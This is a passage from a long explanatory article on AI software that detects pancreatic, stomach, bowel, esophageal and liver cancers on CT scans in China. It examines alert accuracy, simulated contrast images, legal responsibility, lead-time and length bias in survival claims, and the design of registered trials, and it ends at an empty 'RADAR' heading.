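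In this example, an alert the radiologist can confirm is therefore right more than half the time, while one the radiologist cannot confirm is right about once in 43. Calling all 86 patients with unconfirmed alerts would frighten 84 people needlessly, but calling none would miss the two whose lesions only the software had found. The calculation assumes that the software and the radiologist make mistakes independently, but both may mistake the same loop of bowel for a tumor, so the real proportions could be quite different.

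Doctors in Ningbo dismissed about 1,100 alerts, and Wang does not report what became of those patients. Hospitals could follow such patients for two years, as Cao and colleagues did with the healthy people in their training set, to learn how many of the dismissed alerts were right.

### Simulated contrast images

Cao calls the imitation contrast CT that his group is working on a visual "crutch" for the doctor. 郜 and 张 give no results for it, but researchers at DAMO Academy, Fudan University and a Zhejiang hospital have published a model of this kind. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PHASOR*, adapted a program for generating video, treating the slices of a CT as the frames of a film. In training, they mix a compressed version of a real contrast scan with random noise:

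mixture = t × contrast scan + (1 − t) × noise

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real contrast scan). The program uses the patient's plain CT as a reference and learns which way to change the mixture to turn the noise into the contrast scan. A new patient has no contrast scan, so the program starts from noise and moves step by step toward an image that fits the plain CT.

Li and colleagues checked where the simulated dye appeared in 100 test patients. They marked every point that brightened by more than 20 Hounsfield units, the scale on which CT measures density. In images meant to show the dye in the arteries, 54% of the points that the program brightened had also brightened in the real scan. In the later, venous images, the figure was 71%. Part of the mismatch comes from imperfect alignment between the two scans. They also found that training on poorly aligned scans made the program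 more likely to add brightness where there was none. They did not test whether anyone could find a tumor in the images.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *See More, Change Less* that models of this type can create false findings and miss small tumors. Either error could mislead a radiologist. Ductal adenocarcinoma, for example, usually takes up less dye than the gland around it, so a program that brightened the whole pancreas evenly would erase the tumor from the image.

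Even a very good simulation adds no new measurement of the patient. If the same faint smudge on the plain CT causes both PANDA's alert and a dark spot in the simulated image, the radiologist is seeing one piece of evidence twice and could easily mistake the second showing for confirmation.

Research on breast MRI gives some support to the hopeful view. Chen, Dodelzon and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Contrast-Free Breast MRI*, trained programs to detect cancer in different kinds of images and tested them on 473 breasts. They measured the probability that a program would score a randomly chosen breast with cancer higher than one without.

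| Images used | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain MRI | 0.865 |
| Simulated contrast MRI | 0.866 to 0.883 |
| Plain and simulated together | 0.896 to 0.901 |
| Real contrast MRI | 0.945 |

The ranges reflect two ways of training the program that read the simulated images. Combining plain and simulated images closed nearly half the gap to real contrast. Any information the simulation supplies must already have been in the plain scan, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is complementary to the plain scan. Some of the gain may come from averaging two programs' answers, which often helps. Chen and colleagues did not test this by averaging two programs that both read plain scans.

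Doctors are more easily persuaded than these programs. In *The feasibility of deep learning-based synthetic contrast-enhanced CT from nonenhanced CT*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked six radiologists to read plain CTs of 353 emergency patients with abdominal pain, first alone and then with a simulated contrast image. Diagnostic accuracy improved significantly for three of the six, while confidence rose for five. None became significantly better at deciding what to do with the patient, such as whether to admit them, but five became more confident about that too. Confidence rose in wrong answers as well as right ones, which is the main danger for a radiologist deciding whether to call someone about pancreatic cancer.

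Showing doctors where a simulated MRI is unreliable may help them decide when a patient needs real contrast dye. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists compare real and simulated contrast-enhanced breast MRIs from 40 cases. In 30% of assessments, the radiologists judged that relying on the simulated image would have led to a major change in the patient's care. When they also saw a map of the simulation's uncertainty, they said they would skip or postpone the dye in 64% of cases. When the map lowered their confidence, they asked for the dye 88% of the time.

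The safest use of Cao's simulated contrast image would be as a reason to order a real contrast CT, never as a reason to dismiss an alert. A trial could test the image by giving radiologists a mix of correct and false alerts, with and without it. The image would be useful if it added more correct call-backs than mistaken ones.

### Who is responsible for an alert

Chinese legal scholars disagree on who should be held responsible when a doctor ignores an alert or the alert turns out to be wrong. Under the general rule, a harmed patient has to show that the hospital or its staff were at fault. 刘瑞爽 (2025) explains in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* that in some situations the law presumes fault or does not require it. He argues that these rules still work while the AI has little independent influence on care, but fit badly once it acts with enough autonomy to change what caused the harm. He wants legislation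 to set duties for the companies that operate medical AI. In *人工智能医疗中的法律风险防范*, 杨金铭, 王纳 and colleagues also describe responsibility for harm involving medical AI as uncertain.

PANDA seems to fall on the more familiar side of 刘's distinction, since a doctor reviews its alerts and decides what to do. It is harder to say what a competent doctor should do with an alert. Chinese courts compare a doctor's conduct with the standard of medical care at the time. 张晓梅 (2026), in *诊断辅助人工智能应用情境下医疗损害责任认定*, argues that an AI's output does not by itself set that standard. She proposes that doctors have a duty to reconsider the output carefully, and that courts examine how they used and checked it.

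On that approach, a radiologist who studied a flagged scan, found nothing and dismissed the alert would have a reasonable defense even if the patient later developed cancer, but one who never opened the alert would not. The proposal is less helpful for the problem in Ningbo, where the hospital lacks the staff to contact patients who doctors have decided need follow-up. It also doesn't settle how many times a hospital has to call a patient who keeps hanging up.

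What doctors must tell patients about AI is also an open question. In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) discusses it as a challenge to doctors' duty to inform. If hospitals using PANDA told patients at the time of the scan that software would also check their pancreas, and that a doctor might phone about it, fewer patients might mistake the call for a scam.

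## Whether early detection saved the patients' lives

Zhu Kelei, the surgeon who removed Qiu's tumor, told Wang that "you can 100% say AI saved their lives," referring to patients in Ningbo. He has good reason to think so, because fewer than 20% of patients are diagnosed early enough for surgery that might cure them, according to *Factors Associated with Stage at Diagnosis in Pancreatic Cancer*. Most of the rest have only drugs and radiation, which do little against advanced disease.

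Patients with the smallest tumors are far more likely to survive. *Prospective clinical validation of a novel artificial intelligence system for real-time detection* puts five-year survival at about 84% for operable stage IA ductal adenocarcinoma, a tumor of two centimeters or less that has not spread. *AI-powered Early Detection for Pancreatic Cancer Via Non-contrast CT*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry for one of the PANDA trials, gives nearly the same figure, and 2.9% for stage IV, when the cancer has reached distant organs. Jin Gang told 郜 and 张 that 85% of patients survive five years after surgery if the tumor is under one centimeter and has not reached the lymph nodes.

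If PANDA flags a 1.5-centimeter tumor in a man who would otherwise have come back a year later, after the cancer had spread to his liver, the alert may well save his life. But Zhu's claim is about when patients die, and the evidence for it is mostly about cancer stage and survival after diagnosis, either of which can improve without anyone living longer.

### Early stage, longer survival and a later death

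Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 pancreatic cancers a year, 20 early and 80 late. A few years after installing the software, it diagnoses 80 early cancers a year and still 80 late ones. The share of early cancers has risen from 20% to 50%, but the 60 extra cases must be tumors that would have stayed harmless for years, or for good. If early detection is preventing deaths, the number of late cancers should eventually fall.

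Survival after diagnosis can also mislead because screening changes when doctors start counting. Suppose a man's tumor becomes visible to the software in January 2025 and causes pain in January 2027, and treatment would make no difference to him at either date.

| | Diagnosis | Death | Survival after diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | January 2027 | January 2028 | 1 year |
| Alert | January 2025 | January 2028 | 3 years |

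Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer after symptoms appear and dies a year later. If screening had found the cancer two years earlier and he had still died on the same day, his survival after diagnosis would have tripled, from one year to three. The two extra years are lead time, the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. In a group of 100 such patients, two-year survival would rise from 0% to 100%, but none of them would live longer. They would know they had cancer for two more years, and might have an operation.

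For a patient whom treatment does help, the gain has two parts:

gain in survival after diagnosis = lead time + delay in death

Only the second part is a benefit, and a hospital cannot separate the two using only its screened patients, because it does not know when each of them would have been diagnosed without the alert.

### Why a scan tends to find slow-growing tumors

If equal numbers of people develop fast-growing and slow-growing tumors each year, a single scan of everyone will probably find more of the slow-growing ones, because they stay visible for years before causing symptoms, while the fast-growing ones stay visible for only months.

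| | New cases per year | Time visible before symptoms | Present on the day of the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 100 | 6 months | 50 |
| Slow-growing | 100 | 4 years | 400 |

Half of the patients whom doctors diagnose from symptoms have slow-growing tumors, compared with almost nine in ten of those whose tumors the scan finds. If patients with fast-growing tumors live one year after symptoms begin and those with slow-growing tumors live eight, average survival is 4.5 years for patients diagnosed from symptoms and 7.2 years for those diagnosed by the scan, before adding any lead time. Epidemiologists call this length bias. Opportunistic screening is especially prone to it because many patients have only one scan.

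PANDA's results may already show the effect. Neuroendocrine tumors make up less than 5% of pancreatic cancers, but of the five cancers that doctors had missed among the 20,530 Shanghai patients, two were neuroendocrine tumors and two were ductal adenocarcinomas. Five cases are too few to prove much, and doctors at a specialist center may be better at recognizing ductal adenocarcinoma because it is the common type. In Ningbo, about four of the first two dozen cancers were not ductal adenocarcinomas, again more than the national proportions would suggest.

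Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which doctors correctly identify a tumor that would never have harmed the patient. The tumor may grow too slowly, or the patient may die of something else first. After surgery, such a patient counts as cured. No test can tell an overdiagnosed patient from one whose life the operation saved, since both are alive and free of cancer. But the overdiagnosed patient has taken the risks of a major operation without benefiting, and losing part of the pancreas can cause diabetes and trouble digesting food.

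Ductal adenocarcinoma kills most patients so quickly that it is probably seldom overdiagnosed, except in people who are very old or ill. Overdiagnosis is a larger worry with the growths and cysts that may precede cancer. Shen and colleagues describe a study of 1,400 people at high risk in which the first scan showed a cyst in 35.1% and a cancer in one. If doctors removed many of those cysts, most of the operations would do no good.

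One of 郜 and 张's success stories could belong almost anywhere on this scale. A 77-year-old woman surnamed Fan went to a hospital in early 2026 for a checkup after bile duct surgery, and a plain CT led to a diagnosis of early pancreatic cancer. She had an operation and needed no chemotherapy or other drugs afterward. 郜 and 张 do not name the type of cancer. Doctors normally give chemotherapy after removing a ductal adenocarcinoma, so her tumor may have been extremely early or of a milder type, or they may have thought her too old for it.

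### Fang and Qiu

Both men are well. Fang is back at work, according to 央广网. Qiu felt perfectly healthy when he saw Zhu in November 2025, and was growing vegetables on the family farm. He told 郜 and 张 he imagined that if nobody had phoned him, he would have carried on as usual until the pain started, and by then the cancer would have been advanced.

That would be the likely course of an undetected ductal adenocarcinoma, but it is only one possibility for a small neuroendocrine tumor like his. Some of these tumors spread and kill, while others hardly change for years. The European Neuroendocrine Tumor Society's 2023 guidance accepts regular monitoring instead of surgery for tumors of up to two centimeters if they release no excess hormones, cause no symptoms and show no worrying features, such as a widened pancreatic duct or signs of spread. It generally recommends surgery for larger ones.

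Qiu's tumor was under two centimeters and, according to Wang, he had no symptoms, so he might have been a candidate for monitoring. The choice would also have depended on how fast the tumor cells were dividing, which the published accounts leave out, and on how Qiu, at 57, felt about decades of repeat scans. Wang writes that Qiu did not hesitate when Zhu advised surgery. Neither Wang nor 郜 and 张 mention monitoring as an option.

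Fang's case is harder to judge because neither Xinhua nor 央广网 gives the size of his tumor. Fang told Xinhua that without the alert he would have missed his chance. He may be right, since a tumor that had spread by the time it caused symptoms would have been much harder to treat. But his chest scan was for a cough unrelated to his pancreas, and nobody knows how many years the tumor would have taken to cause symptoms. Both accounts mention Steve Jobs, who was diagnosed in 2003 and died of the disease eight years later.

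The alerts probably helped both men, since even a patient who chooses monitoring is better off knowing about the tumor. But the articles make it sound much more certain than it is that either man would otherwise be dead, or would ever have died of this cancer. Zhao, for instance, writes in China Daily that doctors caught Qiu's cancer early enough to save his life.

### What surgery achieves against ductal adenocarcinoma

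Early detection is more likely to have saved the life of the 65-year-old Ningbo man with dizziness, whose 1.5-centimeter tumor was a ductal adenocarcinoma. His daughter told 凤凰网 that her father had been given his life back. Without the alert, he would probably have learned of the cancer only after it caused pain or jaundice, and by then surgeons can seldom remove it.

However, removing a ductal adenocarcinoma often does not cure it. Shen Baiyong, a surgeon at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, says the cancer returns in 70% to 80% of patients after surgery, even when they have preventive chemotherapy. 江庆龄 (2026) quotes him in *“癌中之王”有了新打法，瑞金医院公布最新成果*, on the Chinese science news site 科学网. 王春 and 王懿辉 (2026) report in *全球首个细胞级胰腺癌科研平台开放共享* that median survival after an operation meant to cure is only about 20 months.

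These figures differ from the 84% five-year survival at stage IA because they describe different patients. Most people who have the operation have larger tumors, or cancer in nearby lymph nodes. The Ningbo man, whose tumor was 1.5 centimeters, belongs in the stage IA group only if his lymph nodes were free of cancer, and Jin's 85% applies to smaller tumors. The man was diagnosed in January 2025, less than two years ago, so even if he is still well, he has not reached the five-year mark.

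Press accounts sometimes call patients cured before enough time has passed to know. Xinhua writes that surgery later cured two early-stage cancers from the 2023 study. Cao and colleagues credit the software with only one operation intended to cure, and their study ended too soon after the scans to show whether anyone was cured.

### Stages and operations in Ningbo

夏 reports that one of the 84 pancreatic cancers in the Ningbo hospital's August total was carcinoma in situ, meaning abnormal cells that have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. The 38 operations intended to cure are 45% of the total, more than twice the usual share of under 20%. This is the best sign so far that opportunistic screening finds the disease at a more treatable stage, although about 40 of the 84 cancers were not early even with the software running. The evidence would be stronger with figures from the same hospital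 before November 2024, because hospitals differ in which patients they see and how readily they operate. The hospital could also publish how many late-stage cancers it diagnosed each year before and after it installed the software.

At Shen Baiyong's recurrence rate of 70% to 80%, roughly 8 to 11 of the 38 patients might be cured. The number could be higher, since tumors found by screening tend to be smaller and some patients may have had milder types. But some already had symptoms and would have been diagnosed in time anyway.

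The remaining patients are the ones the software saved, and there is probably at least one. Zhu's claim that it saved "some" of his patients is therefore plausible, but his certainty is harder to defend because he cannot identify them.

### The Shanghai trial

夏 also reports the only direct comparison of survival with and without the software. In a clinical trial in Shanghai, 57% of the cancers in the screened group were apparently early, and 90% of the patients lived at least a year, compared with 49% in a comparison group.

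The figures behind the 41-percentage-point difference come from a newspaper report, and no journal appears to have published the trial. The difference would be very large if early treatment had caused it, but 夏 does not say how many patients took part, which kinds of tumor they had or how the researchers chose the comparison group. If that group consisted of people who came to the hospital in pain, they would have done worse even if the software had made no difference.

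Lead time alone could produce a gap this large. If patients in the comparison group died at a steady rate and 49% were alive a year after diagnosis, then 90% were alive about 1.8 months after diagnosis. If every patient had been diagnosed just over ten months earlier but died on the same date, those 1.8 months would become a full year, and one-year survival would be 90%.

Ten months is a believable lead time. PANDA flagged Cao Kai's late teacher on a plain CT taken ten months before his diagnosis, and REDMOD, the Mayo Clinic's model, typically flagged cancers 475 days before diagnosis. Neither example shows that lead time explains the Shanghai result. The researchers could test this explanation by publishing survival rates at three and five years, since a gap due only to a ten-month lead time would shrink as nearly everyone in both groups died.

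### Where the figure of 9.8 years comes from

Zhang Ling, of DAMO Academy, gave 夏 a figure that appears in the article as a "five-year survival rate" of 9.8 years for pancreatic cancer found through screening and monitoring, about eight years better than for other patients. The figure is actually a median survival time, not a rate, so half the patients lived longer than 9.8 years. The article gives it directly after PANDA's accuracy figures, so a reader could easily mistake it for a result of the software.

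Earlier research followed people at high risk of pancreatic cancer who had regular checks. Those whose ductal adenocarcinoma was found through the checks had a median survival of 9.8 years, compared with 1.5 years for those diagnosed outside surveillance. Cao and colleagues cite these figures in the introduction to their 2023 article, but the research did not involve PANDA.

Lead time can hardly explain all of a gap of more than eight years, since even REDMOD's researchers looked only about three years back from diagnosis. Some of the difference may well be a real benefit, which is encouraging for early detection in general. But part of it could come from slower-growing tumors, or from differences between people who keep their appointments and people who don't.

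The figure does not apply to opportunistic screening, partly because people under surveillance know they are at risk and doctors examine them repeatedly, usually with MRI or endoscopic ultrasound. A patient in Ningbo has a plain CT for some other complaint and may not have another for years. In Jiaxing, most patients ignored the call that followed their scan.

Even close surveillance often finds pancreatic cancer too late. Shen and colleagues describe an international group of 2,500 people at high risk, 13 of whom developed a new high-risk lesion. The lesions appeared a median of 11 months after an earlier screening exam, and 77% had already grown beyond the pancreas. If a tumor can go from undetected to inoperable within a year, a single scan is unlikely to catch it in time.

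### Four registered trials

At least four registered studies of PANDA and its successors could add evidence on outcomes. One has two rows in the table because it changed so much between versions of its registry entry.

| Registration | Planned size | Design | Survival an outcome? | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCT06638866 | 5,000 | No unscreened group | Yes, over five years | December 2030 |
| NCT07117045 | 400,000 | One group, yearly scans | Not a main outcome | December 2032 |
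| NCT06643715, 2025 version | 1,000,000 | Radiologists randomly given the real software or a sham | Yes, for three years from diagnosis | October 2026 |
| NCT06643715, March 2026 version | 100,000 | One group at one hospital | No | August 2027 |
| NCT06528223 | 200,000 | Three groups, set by the software's result | Yes, for three years from diagnosis | December 2027 |

**NCT06638866** is Jin's trial, which includes Jiaxing Second Hospital. Its entry on Syfrah lists the share of cancers found early, survival and harms among the outcomes. The trial's size, 5,000, is hard to interpret. If that is the number of people scanned, it should find one or two cancers at most. But its two groups consist only of people whose scans the software has flagged as cancer or a possible precursor. If the trial enrolls 5,000 of those, and the same share of them have cancer as in Ningbo's first year, it would find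 about 85 cancers. Either way, the trial has no control group.

**NCT07117045** recruits people aged 50 and over without symptoms, mainly at commercial checkup centers, and runs PANDA on a low-dose chest CT every year. Its outcomes include the share of tumors that surgeons can remove. It also tracks unnecessary invasive tests and operations, which makes it the most useful of the four for measuring harm. The yearly scans should also show how many cancers appear between checks.

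The trial registered as NCT06643715 used to be the most promising. The version that MedPath copied in 2025 described a large randomized trial of PANDA Plus in which the comparison group of radiologists would use a fake version of the software. The researchers planned to compare the stage of the cancers, how many of them surgeons could remove, and how long patients lived. They also planned to measure how well the software detected tumors in patients with no symptoms, normal blood markers and a plain CT that looked clear, which would have tested the claim that it finds tumors that people cannot see.

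The version updated in March 2026 has the same registration number as the large randomized trial of PANDA Plus but describes a different study. The new study tests PANDA Pro on a tenth as many people, at one hospital, with no random assignment and no survival outcome. The change came after April 2025, when Epistemonikos, a database of medical research, added the randomized version. The registration does not include a reason for the change, and a randomized result now seems unlikely to come from it.

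The official title of NCT06528223, given in Tundra Space's *Research of the Application of Artificial Intelligence Model "PANDA"* (2024), misleadingly calls it a randomized controlled trial. According to Syfrah (2024), the trial groups patients by the software's result: ductal adenocarcinoma, another lesion, or normal. Comparing people who probably have cancer with people who probably do not can show whether the software is accurate, but not whether an alert helps. The trial's entry has not changed since July 2024 and still lists it as not yet recruiting.

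NCT06528223 also measures survival from diagnosis, so its results are subject to lead-time bias. The original randomized version of NCT06643715 had the same problem and excluded patients who did not return for follow-up.

### The 2026 review and a trial that could settle the question

Khan and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in their October 2026 review. They distinguish four claims that researchers often confuse: that a program performs well on test data, that its results hold for real patients, that those results would change a doctor's decision, and that patients are better off as a result. Detection on CT is among the best-tested uses of AI in pancreatic cancer, but they found no study showing that it affected stage, surgery or survival.

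They conducted an expert review rather than a systematic search, and they warn against taking it as proof that no such study exists. They also considered only peer-reviewed work in English, which would have excluded an unpublished or Chinese-language report of the Shanghai trial. Still, a clear demonstration that AI screening prevents deaths from pancreatic cancer would have been hard to overlook.

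A trial could test whether early detection saves lives by randomly deciding which patients' alerts doctors see, then counting deaths in both groups from the date of the scan. Counting from the scan rather than from diagnosis prevents an earlier diagnosis from making survival look longer. Finding more slow-growing or harmless tumors would not skew the result either, because it does not reduce the number of deaths. The count should include deaths from surgery and keep patients who never return in their original group.

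Such a trial would have to be very large. At the accuracy Cao and colleagues project, PANDA Plus would produce 111 alerts per 100,000 people, 11 of them for real cancers. If 10 of those 11 patients would die within five years without an alert, and 6 with one, the software would save four lives per 100,000 scans. That would be a fine result, but most pancreatic cancer deaths over the five years would be from tumors that were not yet visible on the scan. Among people aged 50 to 74, there might be about 75 pancreatic cancer deaths per 100,000 without the software and 71 with it.

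The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who die in the two groups, and the factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With death rates of 75 and 71 per 100,000, the trial would need about 7 million people per group.

Researchers could cut this number by about 90% if they ran the software on everyone's scans and compared only the people it flagged. Out of every 111 flagged people, 10 would die in one group and 6 in the other. The trial would need about 800 flagged patients per group, and finding them would take about 1.4 million scans. That is close to the million that the Zhejiang researchers originally planned for, and far fewer than the 20 million uses that DAMO Academy reports for its cancer software. But the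 calculation assumes that every patient returns when called. If only one in ten did, the trial would need more than 100 times as many people.

A trial would be ethically difficult because half the flagged patients would have an alert that nobody acted on. Shen and colleagues think researchers are unlikely ever to run a trial that leaves a group of high-risk people unscreened. A trial in ordinary patients would be easier to justify, because most hospitals do not have the software and so receive no alerts. Hospitals could install it in random order and store their scans until then. Researchers would later run the software on the stored scans to find out whom it would have flagged, so nobody would have withheld a known result. This design would need more people than the simple calculation gives, because patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other.

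Comparing new patients with those of earlier years would be cheaper but much less reliable, because treatment is changing quickly. In a trial of 500 people with advanced pancreatic cancer, the drug daraxonrasib extended survival from 6.7 months to 13.2, according to 澎湃新闻's *胰腺癌药物研发取得重要突破* (2026). When Shen Baiyong's team gave patients chemotherapy, a targeted drug and immunotherapy before surgery, tumors shrank markedly in 87% of them, compared with about 30% on chemotherapy alone in the past. A hospital that installed PANDA in 2024 could therefore see survival improve by 2028 even if the software had no effect.

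## Detecting other cancers on the same scan

Besides PANDA, DAMO Academy has published programs that look for stomach, bowel and esophageal cancer on plain CT. It wants hospitals to run all of them on the same scan, with each program issuing its own alerts. 新快报's *继胰腺、胃、肠癌后，阿里达摩院发布食管癌筛查AI模型* (2026) reports that the company hopes one plain CT will eventually cover the seven cancers that kill the most people in China. 陈 lists these as lung, liver, stomach, bowel, esophageal, pancreatic and breast cancer.

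Few routine scans show all seven organs. A chest CT includes most of the esophagus but only the top of the abdomen, while an abdominal CT includes most of the abdomen but only the lower end of the esophagus.

### Why hollow organs are harder than the pancreas

The stomach changes shape with every meal, and food inside it can hide a tumor or look like one. Early stomach cancer grows in the inner lining, which is about 0.7 to 1.5 millimeters thick, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances, comparative performance, and data requirements of artificial intelligence-assisted technologies*. A routine CT slice can be 5 millimeters thick, so the scanner may average a thin tumor with the healthy tissue around it. As recently as 2023, *Cluster-Induced Mask Transformers for Effective Opportunistic Gastric Cancer Screening on Non-contrast CT*, a study partly carried out at DAMO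 Academy, described it as unknown whether plain CT could reveal the disease early.

The bowel has a similar problem. Patients empty it before a colonoscopy but not before a routine CT, and its contents make the images very hard to read, according to 环球网. The esophagus is narrow and collapses when empty, and the movement of the heart and large blood vessels beside it interferes with the image.

Training is harder too, because tumor outlines copied from contrast CT fit a moving organ less well. For the esophagus, the researchers also used endoscopy reports to locate each lesion.

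The table shows how the three programs performed on ordinary patients. The figures for GRAPE, the stomach program, come from the review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues. *Colorectal cancer detection using non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the source for COCA, the bowel program. The figures for EAGLE, the esophagus program, come from 新快报.

| | GRAPE | COCA | EAGLE |
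|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients with cancer | 3,470 | 1,321 | Not reported |
| Training patients without it | 3,250 | 1,357 | Not reported |
| Sensitivity | 88.7% and 91.9% at two regional hospitals | 88.2% and 86.6% in two groups | 90% |
| Specificity | 95.1% and 86.1% | 99.5% and 99.8% | 99.2% |
| False alarms per 100,000 people without the cancer | 4,900 and 13,900 | 500 and 200 | 800 |
| Missed cancers flagged | 7 | 5 | Not reported |

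### GRAPE and the stomach

Zhejiang Cancer Hospital and DAMO Academy published GRAPE in 2025. In its internal test, GRAPE had a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The South China Morning Post reports that these were 21.8 and 14 points higher than those of radiologists working without it.

GRAPE's specificity fell from 96.8% in the internal test to 90.5% at outside centers. The researchers then ran the program on 78,593 consecutive plain CTs from the cancer hospital and two regional hospitals. At one of the regional hospitals, specificity was only 86.1%, which means the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, more than four times the 3.2% in the internal test. Sensitivity there was slightly higher than at the other regional hospital, which suggests that the cutoff for an alert may have been too low for its scans. A higher cutoff might remove some of the false alarms, but it would miss more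 cancers.

About 24% of the people GRAPE flagged at one regional hospital had stomach cancer, and 18% at the other. *Stratified management of residual gastric cancer risk after Helicobacter pylori eradication* compares these rates with 1.16% in traditional screening and calls the approach revolutionary. But the two methods were used on different kinds of people. GRAPE's rates, together with its reported sensitivity and specificity, imply that roughly 2% to 3% of everyone tested at the regional hospitals had stomach cancer. China has about 360,000 new cases a year, or 26 per 100,000 people. If stomach cancer were that rare among the people scanned, fewer than 1 in 200 of GRAPE's alerts would be correct, even with the better hospital's specificity.

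GRAPE makes more sense as a second filter, after the questionnaires that now select 20% to 25% of people for a gastroscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. If 1.16% of those selected have cancer, 7% to 18% of GRAPE's alerts on their scans would be correct, assuming that the questionnaire's errors and the software's errors are independent. Many people would avoid a gastroscopy, but GRAPE would miss about one cancer in ten.

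Another problem is that many patients may refuse the follow-up test. Cheng Xiangdong, a stomach surgeon at Zhejiang Cancer Hospital, said in a DAMO Academy video that fewer than 30% of patients in China are willing to have an endoscopy when a doctor advises it. An AI alert may persuade more of them, but they would still need to have the endoscopy.

The seven missed cancers were in patients who had already been diagnosed when researchers looked back at their scans. GRAPE flagged plain CTs taken 2 to 10 months earlier. One patient, a 45-year-old with locally advanced cancer, had been scanned for lung nodules six months before. These cases show that GRAPE can detect some tumors months before diagnosis, but not how often, since the researchers started from people they knew had cancer. Only about a quarter of the cancers at the regional hospitals were at stage T1 or T2, which means they had not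 grown beyond the muscle of the stomach wall. GRAPE's overall sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects the thinnest tumors.

*Clinical Evaluation of GRAPE Model for Gastric Cancer Screening*, a prospective study, is recruiting patients who are having a chest or abdominal CT. MedPath lists its target as one million patients.

### COCA and the bowel

COCA, which DAMO Academy developed with Guangdong Provincial People's Hospital and others, makes far fewer false alarms. It locates the bowel, then searches it for tumors. Its developers gave it extra training on tumors under three centimeters. In a study with 10 radiologists, its sensitivity was 20.4 percentage points higher than theirs. AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) reports that the gains were mostly in the rectum and the last bend of the colon, where about 40% of bowel cancers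 grow.

The researchers tested an initial and an improved version of the model on 27,433 consecutive patients in two groups. Alibaba Cloud's *DAMO Academy Unveils COCA AI Model for Colorectal Cancer Detection* reports a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 99.8% for all of them, but those results are for the second group of about 18,400. In the first group of about 9,000, specificity was 99.5%, which means the false-alarm rate was two and a half times as high.

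In the second group, 63.4% of alerts were correct, far better than the roughly 10% that Cao and colleagues projected for PANDA Plus. Much of the advantage comes from how common bowel cancer was in this group, about one patient in 250 judging from the figures. If only one in 1,000 had it, about 30% of alerts would be correct, which would still be good for a screening test.

COCA flagged five bowel cancers that doctors had missed, or about one in every 5,500 patients. According to AJMC, the cancers were in emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. None seems to have come from a routine checkup, the setting closest to screening healthy people. The researchers plan two prospective studies, one of them a screening program for symptom-free people aged 45 to 75.

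Many of the false alarms were for real conditions such as Crohn's disease, diverticulitis and appendicitis, which need attention anyway. However, the program only looks for cancer, while a colonoscopy can also prevent it, because the doctor can remove growths before they turn malignant. A patient who skipped a colonoscopy because of a clear COCA result would lose that protection.

### EAGLE and the esophagus

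EAGLE is the newest of the three. DAMO Academy announced it in September 2026 with Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center, Sichuan Cancer Hospital and others, after tests on more than 80,000 cases in three countries. China has about half of the world's esophageal cancer. 新快报 reports that over 95% of patients survive at least five years when doctors find the cancer early enough to remove it through an endoscope.

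EAGLE detects 52.5% of lesions that are not yet invasive cancer, which radiologists have little chance of seeing on plain CT. It did no worse on the low-dose scans common at checkup centers, which Cao Kai considers harder for PANDA.

Press reports do not say how many of the cancers doctors had overlooked. Zhou Jian, a radiologist at Sun Yat-sen, said the next step was to link the alerts to radiologists' review and endoscopy referral, and to study prospectively whether this finds more early lesions.

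### LiON and the 15 overlooked metastases

DAMO Academy's liver program, LiON, analyzes contrast CT scans. Doctors normally order these scans because they suspect a disease or are monitoring a known one, so LiON assists diagnosis rather than screening healthy people.

In *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model on 6,443 patients to diagnose malignant liver tumors and tested it on past scans from 22,251 others. Its area under the curve was 0.975, and 0.924 in patients with cirrhosis, whose scarred livers are harder to read. They then used the model on 10,333 patients in routine care at Shengjing Hospital in northeast China. Over two months it helped doctors find 51 lesions they had overlooked, 15 of them malignant. Doctors amended 37 reports and referred 22 cases to a team of specialists.

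The headline of Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) is misleading. The article describes the 15 as liver metastases, which are cancers that began in another organ and spread to the liver. Most of these patients probably knew they had cancer. The software showed that it had spread further, which can change the treatment completely but is not the early discovery of a new disease. Xinhua also writes that the finding changed these patients' treatment plans, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues report changes only in "a subset of patients."

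The count is nevertheless better evidence of missed tumors than the retrospective counts for PANDA, GRAPE and COCA. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis* describes a procedure in which a radiologist read each scan without the software while LiON analyzed it separately, and a senior radiologist or a panel resolved any disagreement. The researchers therefore knew what the radiologist had concluded before anyone saw the software's answer, and they could act on a missed lesion while the patient was still under care. In PANDA's retrospective test, the alerts came months after the scans, and only one patient returned for an MRI.

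The trial took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, and a second radiologist might have caught some of the 15 as well. A lesion that both the radiologist and LiON missed would not have caused a disagreement, so it could easily have gone unnoticed. Shengjing Hospital now plans a randomized trial at several centers, according to Tundra Space's *Pragmatic RCT of AI-Assisted Reading for Malignant Hepatic Lesions on CE-CT*. That trial will first test whether reading with AI is no worse than standard reading, within a set margin, at catching dangerous tumors.

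A different liver program, LEAF, is designed for plain CT. TrialX's *LEAF (Liver Tumor dEtection And classiFication AI)* describes a trial on about 2,500 patients at the First Affiliated Hospital of Zhejiang University, starting in July 2026. That is a small number for counting missed cancers, since the trial would find only about four at LiON's rate of one per 690 patients.

### RADAR and its 146 findings

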